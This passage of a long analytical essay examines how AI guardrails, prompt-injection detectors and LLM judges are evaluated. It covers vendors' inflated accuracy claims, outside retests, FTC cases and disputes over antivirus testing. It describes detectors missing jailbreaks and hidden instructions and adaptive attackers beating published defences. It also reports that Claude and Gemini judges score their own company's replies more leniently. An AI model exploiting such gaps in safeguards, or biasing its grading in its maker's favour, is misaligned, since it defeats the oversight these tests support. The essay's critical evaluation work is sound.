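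By the same arithmetic, Claude comes out worse. It scored other companies' replies about 0.89 points lower than the other models did, but its own company's replies only 0.12 points lower. Keeman and Keeman describe the 0.12-point difference as mild self-criticism, though Claude was much more lenient toward its own company's replies than toward the others. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality that the other models missed, but it still matters because Claude has the most influence on the answer key for empathy.

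In the paper's most alarming result, Gemini rated the handling of crises almost two points higher than the psychologist did, but this difference is based on about 11 replies.

### What self-funding secures

Keeman and Keeman call their judge independent, partly because Keido Labs funded the study itself and has no relationship with Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This gives their findings some credibility. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Mpathic publishes a benchmark of how chatbots respond to people at risk, while the leading AI labs pay it to help improve their models. A company in that position might hesitate to call a client's model the most dangerous judge of the three, as Keido Labs did with Gemini.

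Keido Labs funds its own work, which makes it independent of the companies whose models it tested, but not of its own product, aipsy-judge. By ISO/IEC's definition, the lab's test of aipsy-judge is a first-party test no matter who paid for it. Keeman and Keeman write that the judge answers to a psychologist and not to a vendor, but the psychologist is part of the lab.

Self-funding doesn't make the judge technically independent either. Keeman and Keeman warn that a grader trained by an AI company shares that company's blind spots. Yet aipsy-judge is a modified version of Gemma, an open model from Google, and it learned from scores given by Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They acknowledge that, as a result, the judge inherits those models' shared tendency to mistake flattery for empathy.

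*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), an earlier study of OpenAI's models, was clearer about the lab's own interest. Its conflict of interest statement says that Keido Labs owns the scoring platform, EmpathyC, and that the first author founded the company. The aipsy-judge paper doesn't mention EmpathyC, although Keido Labs describes EmpathyC as the platform it uses to evaluate how AI models behave.

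Failure First has tried to turn independence into a number. Version 1.0 of its scale has seven criteria:

- no single source provides more than 30% of revenue
- the people who make safety decisions are separate from those who make commercial ones
- outsiders regularly audit the organisation's evaluations
- the organisation publishes its safety rules and any changes to them
- funders don't set the research agenda
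- the organisation reports incidents
- it discloses when competition has affected its safety decisions

Each criterion has four grades, from "absent" to "verified", and the total runs from 0 to 21. As of March 2026, Failure First gave itself about 9 and every other organisation 6 or less. It said it published its own score because anyone who proposes such a scale should apply it to themselves. It also argued that even an organisation with no obvious conflicts finds it hard to score well.

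The disclosure is admirable, but the 9 is hard to reconstruct. The project lists three strengths: it funds itself, chooses its own research and has published its safety rules. If grades run from 0 to 3 points, and these strengths count as "self-reported" because nobody has audited them, they earn 2 points each. That makes 6, which is no higher than the best of the others. The project concedes that it has no outside audit and no system for reporting incidents, so the other three points would have to come from the criteria on governance and competition. But it has no formal governance body and says competition hardly applies to it yet.

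The scale also favours small organisations, because a project with no customers can't depend on a customer. Failure First's longer report makes a similar point about a separate measure, the share of 12 relevant facts that an organisation has made public. Failure First scored highest of 17 organisations, with about 5 of the 12, and attributes this to having no revenue and a single operator, not to unusual openness. None of the scale's seven criteria covers whether an organisation tests tools it built itself, so a one-person lab could score well while holding all three roles.

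### Vendors' figures and vendors' benchmarks

Buyers of commercial guardrails often see a single accuracy figure. Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026), a guide for security teams, reports that some vendors claim 95% to 98% or more. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it depends on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts in the test. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate.

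According to Mindgard, a vendor-led evaluation often combines the vendor's own benchmark, some well-known independent ones and a little probing by the customer. Vendors commonly build their benchmarks from public collections of attacks, many of which are old and obvious. A vendor may well have used the same collections to develop its filter, as the imaginary four-person lab did.

The same problem can arise in research papers. PromptSentinel-X, a detector, reached 98.5% accuracy on 465 test items, but Munirathinam objects that the items closely resembled the detector's training data. Munirathinam has a competing tool, but the objection is fair.

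Some builders release benchmarks for others to use. Lakera, which sells a guardrail, has one called PINT, and the developers of the PIGuard detector released NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. A benchmark like this can be good evidence about other builders' tools, though it is weak evidence about its maker's own. For example, the synonym detector caused no false alarms on Munirathinam's own first test set, but it raised prompt-shield's false alarms from 3 to 13 on NotInject.

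A vendor that writes a benchmark for AI safety filters can keep the prompts secret so that rivals can't tune their filters to them, but buyers then have to trust the vendor to score its competitors fairly.

Mindgard sells security tests of AI systems, including the guardrails that protect them. Its guide suggests that buyers ask what an accuracy figure measures, whether the test included attackers who adapt, whether it took place in the buyer's own setting, whether anyone independent checked it, and how testing will continue after the purchase. This is good advice, and following it would also bring Mindgard customers. The guide names no vendor and gives no test results, so readers can't check its warning that guardrails may perform very differently against realistic attacks. Buyers could reasonably ask Mindgard the same questions about its own tests, starting with who checks that the attacks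 it counts as successful really worked.

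## Outside retests of AI safety tools

Anyone who can download a guardrail can run it on prompts that its maker did not choose. Several researchers did this in 2025 and 2026, and many of the guardrails they tested did much worse on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. It is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the guardrails, because the retesters' own choices could also have affected the results.

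### Old prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten free guardrail models from developers such as Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Young measured how often each model gave the right verdict on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The paper gives separate figures for nine of the models, and all nine were less accurate on the new prompts. The drop ranged from 6.5 percentage points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to 57.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had been the most accurate on the public prompts.

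These figures measure accuracy, which depends on the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that blocks very little scores much higher on the public prompts. Readers can roughly estimate the detection rates for harmful prompts from the paper's totals if they assume that each model did about equally well on both groups of harmless prompts.

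| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated detection rate, public | Estimated detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B almost disappears, because the model caught few attacks of either kind. Qwen3Guard's drop does not shrink. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they carry over to new prompts, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of that, because a filter that catches a fifth of all attacks, old and new, would rank near the top.

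One possible cause of a drop like Qwen3Guard's is overfitting, where a tool has adapted to peculiarities of the data its makers used to develop it. It may have learned phrases that recur in public attack collections but little about what makes a request harmful. Another possible cause is contamination, where the test prompts, or near copies of them, were in the training data.

Contamination can happen without bad intent. Some of the public prompts in Young's test had circulated since 2022 or 2023, and a company that gathers attacks from the web to train a filter will probably pick them up. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a page in the documentation of Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, describes a register of scores that flags this problem. The sample entry is for a detector that the company Deepset trained on the dataset used to test it. Young could not determine whether contamination, overfitting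 or something else caused the drops, because that would require knowing what the makers trained on.

The new prompts may also have been harder, or wrongly labelled. Young acknowledges writing prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Young's examples of attacks include a customer who asks to return an item late because their grandmother has died. A guardrail that let this through was arguably right, but the test apparently counted it as a miss. The labellers agreed almost perfectly, which means that they applied the same rules, but a shop might have had different ones. Outsiders can't count the doubtful cases because Young withheld the detailed templates to keep attackers from using them.

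How Young ran the models also matters. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B on the same prompts ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording of the instructions. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so more than a third of its replies were apparently neither a clear "safe" nor a clear "unsafe". Someone who knew the model well might have got usable verdicts from it.

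### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A builder with no new prompts can still get a more trustworthy test result from old ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and used them to train simple filters that read a language model's internal activity.

Builders usually test a filter by cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, split them into five parts, train the filter on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until each part has served as the test. In each round, no prompt is in both the training data and the test, but every dataset is. Fomin had 17 datasets after merging two similar ones, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A filter could score well on those 11 just by recognising the source, for example by learning that anything resembling an old office email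 from the Enron collection is harmless. A program that Fomin trained to name the dataset a prompt came from was right up to 96.6% of the time.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this shortcut:

1. Take one dataset, such as the Enron emails, out of the collection.
2. Train the filter from scratch on the other 16.
3. Run it on the dataset that was left out and record the scores.
4. Put that dataset back, take out the next one and repeat until all 17 have had a turn.
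5. Pool the recorded scores and calculate the result.

Fomin reports the result as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing would give 0.5. For filters based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, so cross-validation inflated the score by 8.4 points. The chance of ranking a pair the wrong way round was 0.4% under cross-validation and 8.8% when Fomin left out one dataset at a time. Across the four language models Fomin tried, the inflation ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

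Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, although the two methods used somewhat different prompts from each dataset. The Llama-based filter caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset without having been trained on it, while a filter based on a small Qwen model caught none. Cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for all four models, so a builder who looked only at those scores could not have predicted these differences.

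The reason the scores fell is less clear. Fomin disabled 14 of one filter's features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the filter's AUC barely changed, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Part of the gap may come from the pooling in step 5, because the 17 filters were trained separately and may not score on quite the same scale.

One weakness of AUC is that it covers all possible thresholds, including ones that no customer would tolerate. In *PromptShield* (2025), a comparison of detectors, Meta's PromptGuard had the highest AUC of the existing tools, at 0.874. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, InjecGuard caught more attacks than PromptGuard, though still only 20.4%. The highest detection rate at that threshold, 94.8%, came from the paper's own new detector, which was tested by the people who built it.

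### Misses that look safe

Fomin built filters for the study, but Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three detectors that anyone can download: one from the company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas checked whether they were well calibrated, meaning that their scores can be read as probabilities. About one in 100 of the texts that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.01 will be attacks.

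For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold at which it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then used the same threshold on other kinds of attack. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed.

| Type of attack | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the dataset used to set the threshold | 55% | 53% | 84% |
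| Jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful instructions hidden in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hidden instructions that contain nothing harmful but take over the model's task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The detectors were good at catching jailbreaks, which Biswas thinks are close to what their makers built them to catch. The false alarm rate didn't carry over from prompts to documents. ProtectAI's detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts used to set its threshold but 40% of the harmless documents.

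The attacks that got through had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, so the detectors rated them as almost certainly safe. A customer who has a person review only the doubtful cases would miss these attacks, because they would not look doubtful. Biswas admits that low scores are partly to be expected, since a missed attack must score below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the typical miss scored two to 30 times lower than the threshold.

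A standard calibration check can miss the problem completely. On harmful hidden instructions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062 by the usual measure, which looks fine, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a detector that scored every text zero would have had an error of about 0.07 by the usual measure.

Biswas also describes three earlier, abandoned versions of the test on hidden instructions. One counted ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, as attacks. The detectors correctly let these through, but the test counted them as misses, which made the detectors' misses look as confident as they do in the final version. An outsider who had stopped there would have published a striking result produced by a labeling error. Even the final version takes all its hidden instructions from one public source.

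### The retesters' choices

Outside tests of Prompt Guard 2 have reported detection rates across almost the whole possible range. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* page gives one rate. Another comes from Singapore's government technology agency, where Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested several guardrails on 929 private prompts for *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. The studies may not all have used the same size of the detector, and the last false alarm rate was calculated from other figures in the paper.

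| Tester | Attacks | Caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas | Jailbreaks | 99% | 17% |
| Mozilla.ai | Gandalf, a public collection | 97% | Not given for this set |
| Fomin | Jailbreaks | 49% | 0.4% |
| Biswas | Deepset's public collection | 47% | 1% |
| Fomin | Attacks hidden in other text | 37% | 0.4% |
| Biswas | Hidden instructions that contain nothing harmful | 31% | 15% |
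| Le and colleagues | Attacks on public service chatbots | 16% | 5% |

A vendor and a critic could support opposite conclusions with accurate figures from this table. The threshold alone makes a big difference. Mozilla.ai also ran the detector on Deepset's collection, using the detector's own threshold, and reports an F1 score of 0.24. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are attacks, and 0.24 would mean catching about 13% of attacks if there were no false alarms. Biswas caught 47% of attacks in the same collection by lowering the threshold to 0.004.

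Some retesters have their own products. Le and colleagues built a guardrail for Singapore's public service chatbots, and it caught 87% of the attacks in their test. Guardrails from Amazon, Meta, ProtectAI and Alibaba caught between 16% and 54%, and one from OpenAI caught 74%. The team had written detailed instructions for its own tool, and these describe the same kind of harmless but commanding request that the test includes to trigger false alarms.

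Amazon's result looks like a mistake. By the paper's figures, its guardrail flagged 59 of the 159 attacks and about 767 of the 770 harmless prompts. With every verdict reversed, it would have beaten the detectors from Meta, ProtectAI and Alibaba at both catching attacks and allowing harmless prompts. An error in connecting the guardrail or reading its output seems much more likely than a product so consistently wrong. Amazon's own engineers would probably have spotted such an error at once.

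Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, also compared the filters built for the study with other firms' guardrails. The study's filters did better on most types of attack, but LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, against 64.7% for Fomin's filter at a similar false alarm rate. The paper reports this openly. It also reports that ProtectAI's detector caught none of those requests, but this doesn't count heavily against the detector because ProtectAI built it to find prompt injection.

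All these tests used fixed lists of prompts, but real attackers can change their approach when something fails. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, whose work Fomin cites, found that 12 published defences mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Most of these defences had first been reported as nearly unbreakable.

### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

The best-documented direct comparison between an advertised figure and a measured one concerns a related product, software that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company, in 2025. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised its AI Content Detector as 98.3% accurate and charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

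Workado's detector used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado had not tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results. The 98.3% figure came from their results on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students also tested the model on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

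The FTC announcement compared "98 percent" with "53 percent", and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". Both are too harsh. The figure comparable to 98 percent is 74.5%, because 53.2% is only the share of AI-written text that the detector caught and leaves out its results on human writing. If half the texts in the test were human-written, and the 74.5% and 53.2% figures come from the same test, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of human writing, whereas a coin toss would flag half.

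The announcement also attributes the lower figure to "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model. Their self-evaluation was careful and complete. The problem arose when another party chose which of their numbers to advertise. The FTC could make its case from the students' published results without running the detector itself.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the claims. The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, bars the company from advertising how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must also post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim. The terms do not require outside testing.

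### Scores that hold up

Outside retests have supported some self-reported scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, retested eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a fixed public set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared the results with the developers' published scores. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and no difference was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare.

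Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not reported one, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was about one point. Either chance or slight inflation could easily explain these differences. Epoch's test could detect inflation only if a score was about four to six points too high. Both sides used the same questions, so comparing the answers question by question would probably reveal smaller differences.

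Epoch's sample is small and far from random. It covers one benchmark and one model per developer, the best that Epoch had tested. The developers are among the most closely watched AI companies, so the sample provides no evidence about four-person labs, or about safety tests at any company. A rerun also can't detect contamination. If a model had trained on the GPQA questions, Epoch's score and the developer's would both be too high by the same amount, so they would still match.

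Even so, these results differ greatly from the guardrail results, most likely because the tests give the person reporting them different amounts of discretion.

| Decision | Developer reporting a GPQA score | Vendor testing its own guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Which items to use | The benchmark's authors decided | The vendor picks or writes them |
| What the right answers are | The benchmark's authors decided | The vendor judges what counts as harmful |
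| Where to set the threshold | Does not arise | The vendor decides |
| How many harmless items to include, and how tricky | Does not arise | The vendor decides |
| How to word the instructions and how many attempts to allow | The developer decides | The vendor decides |

Meta's behaviour fits this explanation. Its GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within Epoch's margin of error, but it entered a specially customised version on Chatbot Arena, where it could choose among private versions. The difference can also appear within one company's results. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from the Brazilian firm Quickium. An early version had an F1 score of 0.87 on 50 prompts the firm had generated with a language model, and 0.67 on 200 prompts from an outside benchmark.

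Guardrails can do well on outside tests too. IBM reports in *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that its Granite Guardian models ranked first on GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets compiled by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and that this confirmed its internal results. But only five of the datasets were new, so familiarity with the others may have helped. The same family of models had mixed results in Young's test.

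A fixed public test does not help much if the vendor can choose which test to report. Workado had a set of fixed results and advertised the best of them, and the maker of a detector like Prompt Guard 2 could likewise report only its best result on public attack collections. Developers of large language models have less freedom to omit GPQA because readers expect to see it, and Epoch noticed when Mistral left it out. Buyers do not seem to expect any guardrail test enough to notice if it were missing.

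## Security products: vendor-supplied tests and paid laboratories

Makers of antivirus software and other security products have argued about tests for decades. Like guardrails, their products have to separate harmful items from harmless ones while attackers look for ways around them. But security vendors have long dealt with specialist testing laboratories, and the two groups share a trade body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Outside testing hasn't settled whose figures to believe, partly because vendors have found ways to influence the tests or avoid them.

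### A buyer's test with the vendor's files

In autumn 2016, an engineer comparing antivirus products tried them on 48 malware samples supplied by Cylance, which made one of the products. Cylance's program, Protect, used machine learning to recognise malware from a file's general features, so it didn't need to have seen the file before.

Protect flagged all 48 samples, and its competitors flagged fewer. The engineer looked more closely and began to doubt that nine of the files were malware. According to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, which draws on an investigation by the news site Ars Technica, checks by the customer, Ars and other researchers found malware in only two of the nine.

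In ISO/IEC's terms this was a second-party test, because a customer ran it to decide what to buy. But Cylance had picked the files. A rival product that missed exactly those nine files would have scored 39 out of 48 (81%), or 39 out of 41 (95%) without the seven harmless files. Protect would have come first either way, but removing the harmless files would have cut its lead from 19 points to 5.

Chad Skipper, a Cylance vice president, denied that the company had deliberately misled customers. Cylance started with real malware and "packed" it, as attackers also do, which means compressing or encrypting a program so that the file looks new but does the same thing when it runs. Skipper said in SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples* that packing sometimes breaks a program, for instance when an installer checks its own contents, so that the file does nothing. Skipper said Cylance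 removes such files when it discovers them.

The seven harmless files are well documented, but nobody has proved that Cylance included them on purpose. The packing explanation is plausible, though it doesn't explain why Cylance didn't run the files on an isolated computer to see whether they still worked before giving them to a customer.

SecurityWeek described the seven files as a false positive rate of just over 14.5%, which is 7 divided by 48. Measured against the harmless files alone, the rate was 100%, since Protect flagged all seven. Neither number is much use, because nobody chose those seven files to represent ordinary software. Some legitimate companies also pack their programs to deter copying. A product that treats packing as suspicious could get a perfect score on Cylance's samples and still routinely block useful programs. To find out whether Protect did this, the buyer would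 have had to pack some harmless programs with the same tools and add them to the samples.

Most of the public criticism came from competitors. Mike Viscuso of Carbon Black said Cylance had put its customers and national security at risk. Luis Corrons of PandaLabs said Cylance let outside testers compare its product with others only if they used Cylance's method. Vikram Phatak, who ran the testing firm NSS Labs, was more sympathetic and thought the problem had been the execution rather than the approach.

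Cylance argued that most outside tests favoured older vendors, who already knew many of the samples. David Harley, an independent researcher, replied that testers mainly use shared lists of known malware to certify products, and that these lists are much less useful for comparing them. A tester who spoke anonymously to SecurityWeek said that most laboratories probably collect fresh threats themselves, but conceded that samples from vendors or public collections could put Cylance at a disadvantage. Cylance had a reasonable complaint about stale samples, similar to the one about old attack prompts in guardrail tests, but its remedy was to use samples that only Cylance had checked.

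### Two lawsuits about testing

A few months later, in February 2017, the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs to stop it from publishing a group test of software that protects computers from attack, just before the planned release. CrowdStrike had earlier hired NSS to test its Falcon product privately and was unhappy with the work. It alleged that NSS then obtained Falcon for the public test through a reseller, in breach of CrowdStrike's licence terms, and that the test was incomplete. NSS defended its right to publish. A federal judge in Delaware refused to block the release, and the published results included a poor, partial score for Falcon.

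Licence terms can let security vendors block tests of their products without most buyers noticing. Vendors have often forbidden customers to run comparative tests, or to publish the results, without permission. In 2003, a New York court stopped the antivirus maker Network Associates from using such a clause, because its wording misled customers. But a laboratory that risks a lawsuit each time it tests an unwilling vendor's product will probably choose products from more willing vendors.

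CrowdStrike and NSS reached a confidential settlement in May 2019. NSS retracted its 2017 assessment, conceding that the test had been incomplete and that Falcon had not been properly configured with its prevention features switched on. By NSS's own account, then, CrowdStrike had good reason to object to the bad result it had tried to suppress. It is uncertain how much the concession proves, since NSS made it to end a lawsuit. Whether or not the test was flawed, its score had been public for more than two years by the time NSS retracted it.

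NSS filed its own lawsuit in September 2018, accusing CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to boycott testers who didn't follow AMTSO's new testing standard. The defendants denied this, and AMTSO said that following the standard was voluntary.

The standard mostly tells testers what to disclose. A tester who claims to follow it signs a list of commitments, which SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a plan for testing guardrails, reproduces:

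- announce the test on AMTSO's website before it starts
- analyse all the products fairly and equally
- tell participants about any known imbalance in the design
- disclose material conflicts of interest and how the test was funded
- charge no additional fee for being a test subject, although the tester may charge for participation

None of these commitments settles who should write the attacks, and all of them depend largely on the tester's honesty.

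The main dispute was over giving vendors advance notice of tests. NSS wanted to test products as customers would find them, and a vendor that knows a test is coming can prepare a special configuration or watch for the tester's traffic. Supporters replied that notice lets a vendor spot a badly installed product before the tester publishes a misleading score. The mistake NSS later conceded in the Falcon test is an example of this problem.

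These positions are easier to reconcile than the lawsuit suggests. A tester can announce a test and let each vendor check its product's settings, while keeping the attacks secret and recording any changes the vendor makes. This leaves some room for special treatment, but less than a test with vendor-supplied samples does.

NSS dropped its claims against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET in late 2019, so no court decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott. NSS closed in 2020.

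### Evolv's two reports

Paying for an outside test gives a vendor another kind of influence. Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from keys and phones, and its customers include stadiums and schools. Evolv paid the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, to test the scanner. NCS4 produced a 25-page public report and a 52-page private one. The finding that the scanner had detected large knives 58% of the time appeared only in the private report.

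The BBC reported in 2022 that this figure came from 24 walk-throughs, so the scanner caught about 14 knives and missed about 10. With such a small sample, the margin of error for the detection rate runs from roughly 39% to 77%. Even 77% is far below what a headteacher would expect from a machine sold to keep weapons out of a school.

The trade publication IPVM obtained correspondence showing that Evolv had edited a draft of the report. Evolv defended keeping details private by saying they could help people smuggle weapons past the scanner. This is a real concern, and the edits alone don't prove that Evolv meant to deceive anyone. But a public report could give the overall detection rate without revealing which knives got through or where people had carried them. Customers need that rate to decide whether to add metal detectors or bag searches.

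Someone who read only the public report would have seen a university's name on it and might reasonably have taken it for a third-party test. NCS4 ran the test, so Evolv did not hold all three roles, but Evolv paid NCS4 and had some control over what the public saw.

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The complaint described a school stabbing in which a student used a seven-inch knife that the scanner had missed. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and said the case concerned its past marketing, not the effectiveness of its technology. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners' performance.

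The order applies a general rule of American advertising law, under which a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it makes the claim. An FTC policy statement from 1984 lists what counts towards a reasonable basis:

- the type of claim and the type of product
- the harm if the claim is false and the benefit if it is true
- the cost of getting evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

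If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company must have at least the tests it mentions.

The rule is a modest check on safety claims. It allows a company to rely on its own evaluation, without an outside tester, if the evidence is good enough. It doesn't generally require companies to publish that evidence, and the FTC usually examines it only after a product is on sale. When the FTC stepped in over Workado's AI-text detector, evidence that the advertising went too far already existed. Under this rule, the imaginary four-person lab that advertises a 97% detection rate would struggle to defend its claim if it knew that its filter caught only 87% of new attacks.

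### Several perfect scores

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, tried to make its results harder to reduce to one flattering number. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate the methods of known hackers step by step against each vendor's product, then publish what the product detected at each step. Vendors pay to take part, but MITRE chooses the attacks. MITRE gives no overall scores or rankings, so vendors produce their own, and several have claimed 100% in the same round.

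They can do this without lying. Suppose an attack has 16 steps, made up of 80 smaller actions (the results below are invented):

| Product | What happened in the test | What the vendor can advertise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Noticed something in all 16 steps, but only 58 of the 80 actions | "100% of attack steps detected" |
| B | Noticed 71 actions, then all 80 after the vendor changed its settings | "100% detection" |
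| C | Recorded all 80 actions in its logs, but raised an alert for only 45 | "100% visibility" |
| D | Raised an alert for all 80, and for most of the harmless activity too | "100% of attacks detected" |

A patient reader can use detailed results to tell these products apart, which would be impossible if each vendor had run its own test and published only the last column. However, few buyers have the time or training to work through the results, and the advertisements reach many more people. Publishing everything therefore limits what vendors can get away with telling experts much more than what they can tell everyone else.

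Participation fell from 19 vendors in 2024 to 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among those that left, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Preparing for a round does take engineers away from other work. But all three had also advertised excellent results from 2024, and a company that already has a perfect score has little to gain from entering again.

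When a tester publishes every result, the safest way for a vendor to avoid a bad one is not to enter. Other laboratories reduce the risk of entering. AV-Comparatives, for example, certified nine products in a 2026 test of software that detects intrusions. It publicly lists only products that pass and gives the other vendors private feedback. This probably encourages nervous vendors to enter and helps them fix problems, but buyers still cannot tell, as Dye described, whether a missing product failed or never took the test.

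### The first laboratory tests of guardrails

Commercial laboratories started to apply these methods to guardrails in 2026. The arrangements differ in who pays, who picks the attacks and whether a vendor can stop publication.

| | SecureIQLab's planned comparison | SecureIQLab's test for F5 | NSS Labs' guardrail tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | SecureIQLab, which also sells marketing rights to the results | F5 "engaged" the lab; payment not stated | Not stated; Keysight Technologies is "lead partner" |
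| Who picks the attacks | SecureIQLab | SecureIQLab, according to F5 | NSS Labs, which consulted vendors on the method |
| Can a vendor stop publication? | Only on three grounds, which the lab judges | Not stated | Not stated |

SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Austin, Texas, advertised its services in March with the slogan "Your vendors grade their own homework. We grade differently." Its plan lists 18 products under consideration, from companies such as Google, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, F5 and Check Point, which owns Lakera. The lab can buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer it, although a restrictive licence could still be an obstacle.

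The plan has 32 scenarios. Eight cover what users type, 13 cover what the model produces and three cover documents the model looks up. The remaining eight measure false alarms, using harmless material that looks suspicious, such as a training document about prompt injection or a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. The plan describes the purpose of each scenario but not the attacks, and refers readers to the lab for details.

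SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and asks the vendor to comment on the setup before testing begins. This should prevent the kind of mistake that NSS conceded in the Falcon case, and it stops vendors from tuning their products for the test. Vendors then see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. The lab retests only if it confirms a configuration error. It applies any change in scoring to all vendors and makes the final decision on disputes.

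The scores depend on how well a product logs attacks as well as whether it stops them. A product gets full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a useful log, and 25% for logging it but letting it through. A filter that blocks and logs 900 of 1,000 attacks and logs the other 100 as they pass would score 92.5%, while one that blocks 970 but logs none would score about 73%. Logs matter to a large company that has to investigate incidents, but a customer who mainly wants to stop attacks should ask for the detection rate.

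A vendor can ask to withdraw its product, but the lab decides. The vendor may ask if the product is outside the plan's scope or isn't yet generally available, or if the lab decides that publishing the result would not serve the public interest, which is a vague criterion. Vendors can also ask to withdraw until the dispute period ends, by which time they have seen their preliminary results. A product withdrawn after testing appears in the results as "Tested, not published", so readers would at least learn that a result existed, which they can't learn from AV-Comparatives' list of certified products.

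The lab says the comparison is independently funded and that no vendor commissioned it. But vendors must buy the right to use their results in advertising, and a vendor with a poor result has no reason to pay. The lab therefore earns more if more products do well, or if each does well at something. This incentive is weaker than the influence of a single client, because the lab also needs buyers to believe its grades, and a test that every product passes would soon be worth little.

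Palo Alto Networks, for example, advertises on its website perfect scores from an earlier SecureIQLab test of cloud firewalls. It also describes itself as "one of only eight vendors" to pass part of an evaluation that compared 11 vendors.

The trade body AMTSO's listing for the guardrail comparison, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. The comparison seems to have received little or no coverage by early December. The plan allows for delays, for example to give vendors time to fix newly discovered weaknesses.

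### One vendor's 98.36%

SecureIQLab had already tested one of the 18 products, F5's AI Guardrails, separately. F5 (2026) announced in March that the product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. On its promotional page for the test, F5 says that it engaged the lab but had no part in designing or running the test. The same page rounds the number of attacks up to "20K+".

The arithmetic is right, but the announcement gives no false alarm rate. It also lists results for only five of the ten attack categories. All five are above the overall score, so the other five must be lower on average. The promotional page includes a result for one of the other five, a score of 95.7% for preventing unsafe outputs.

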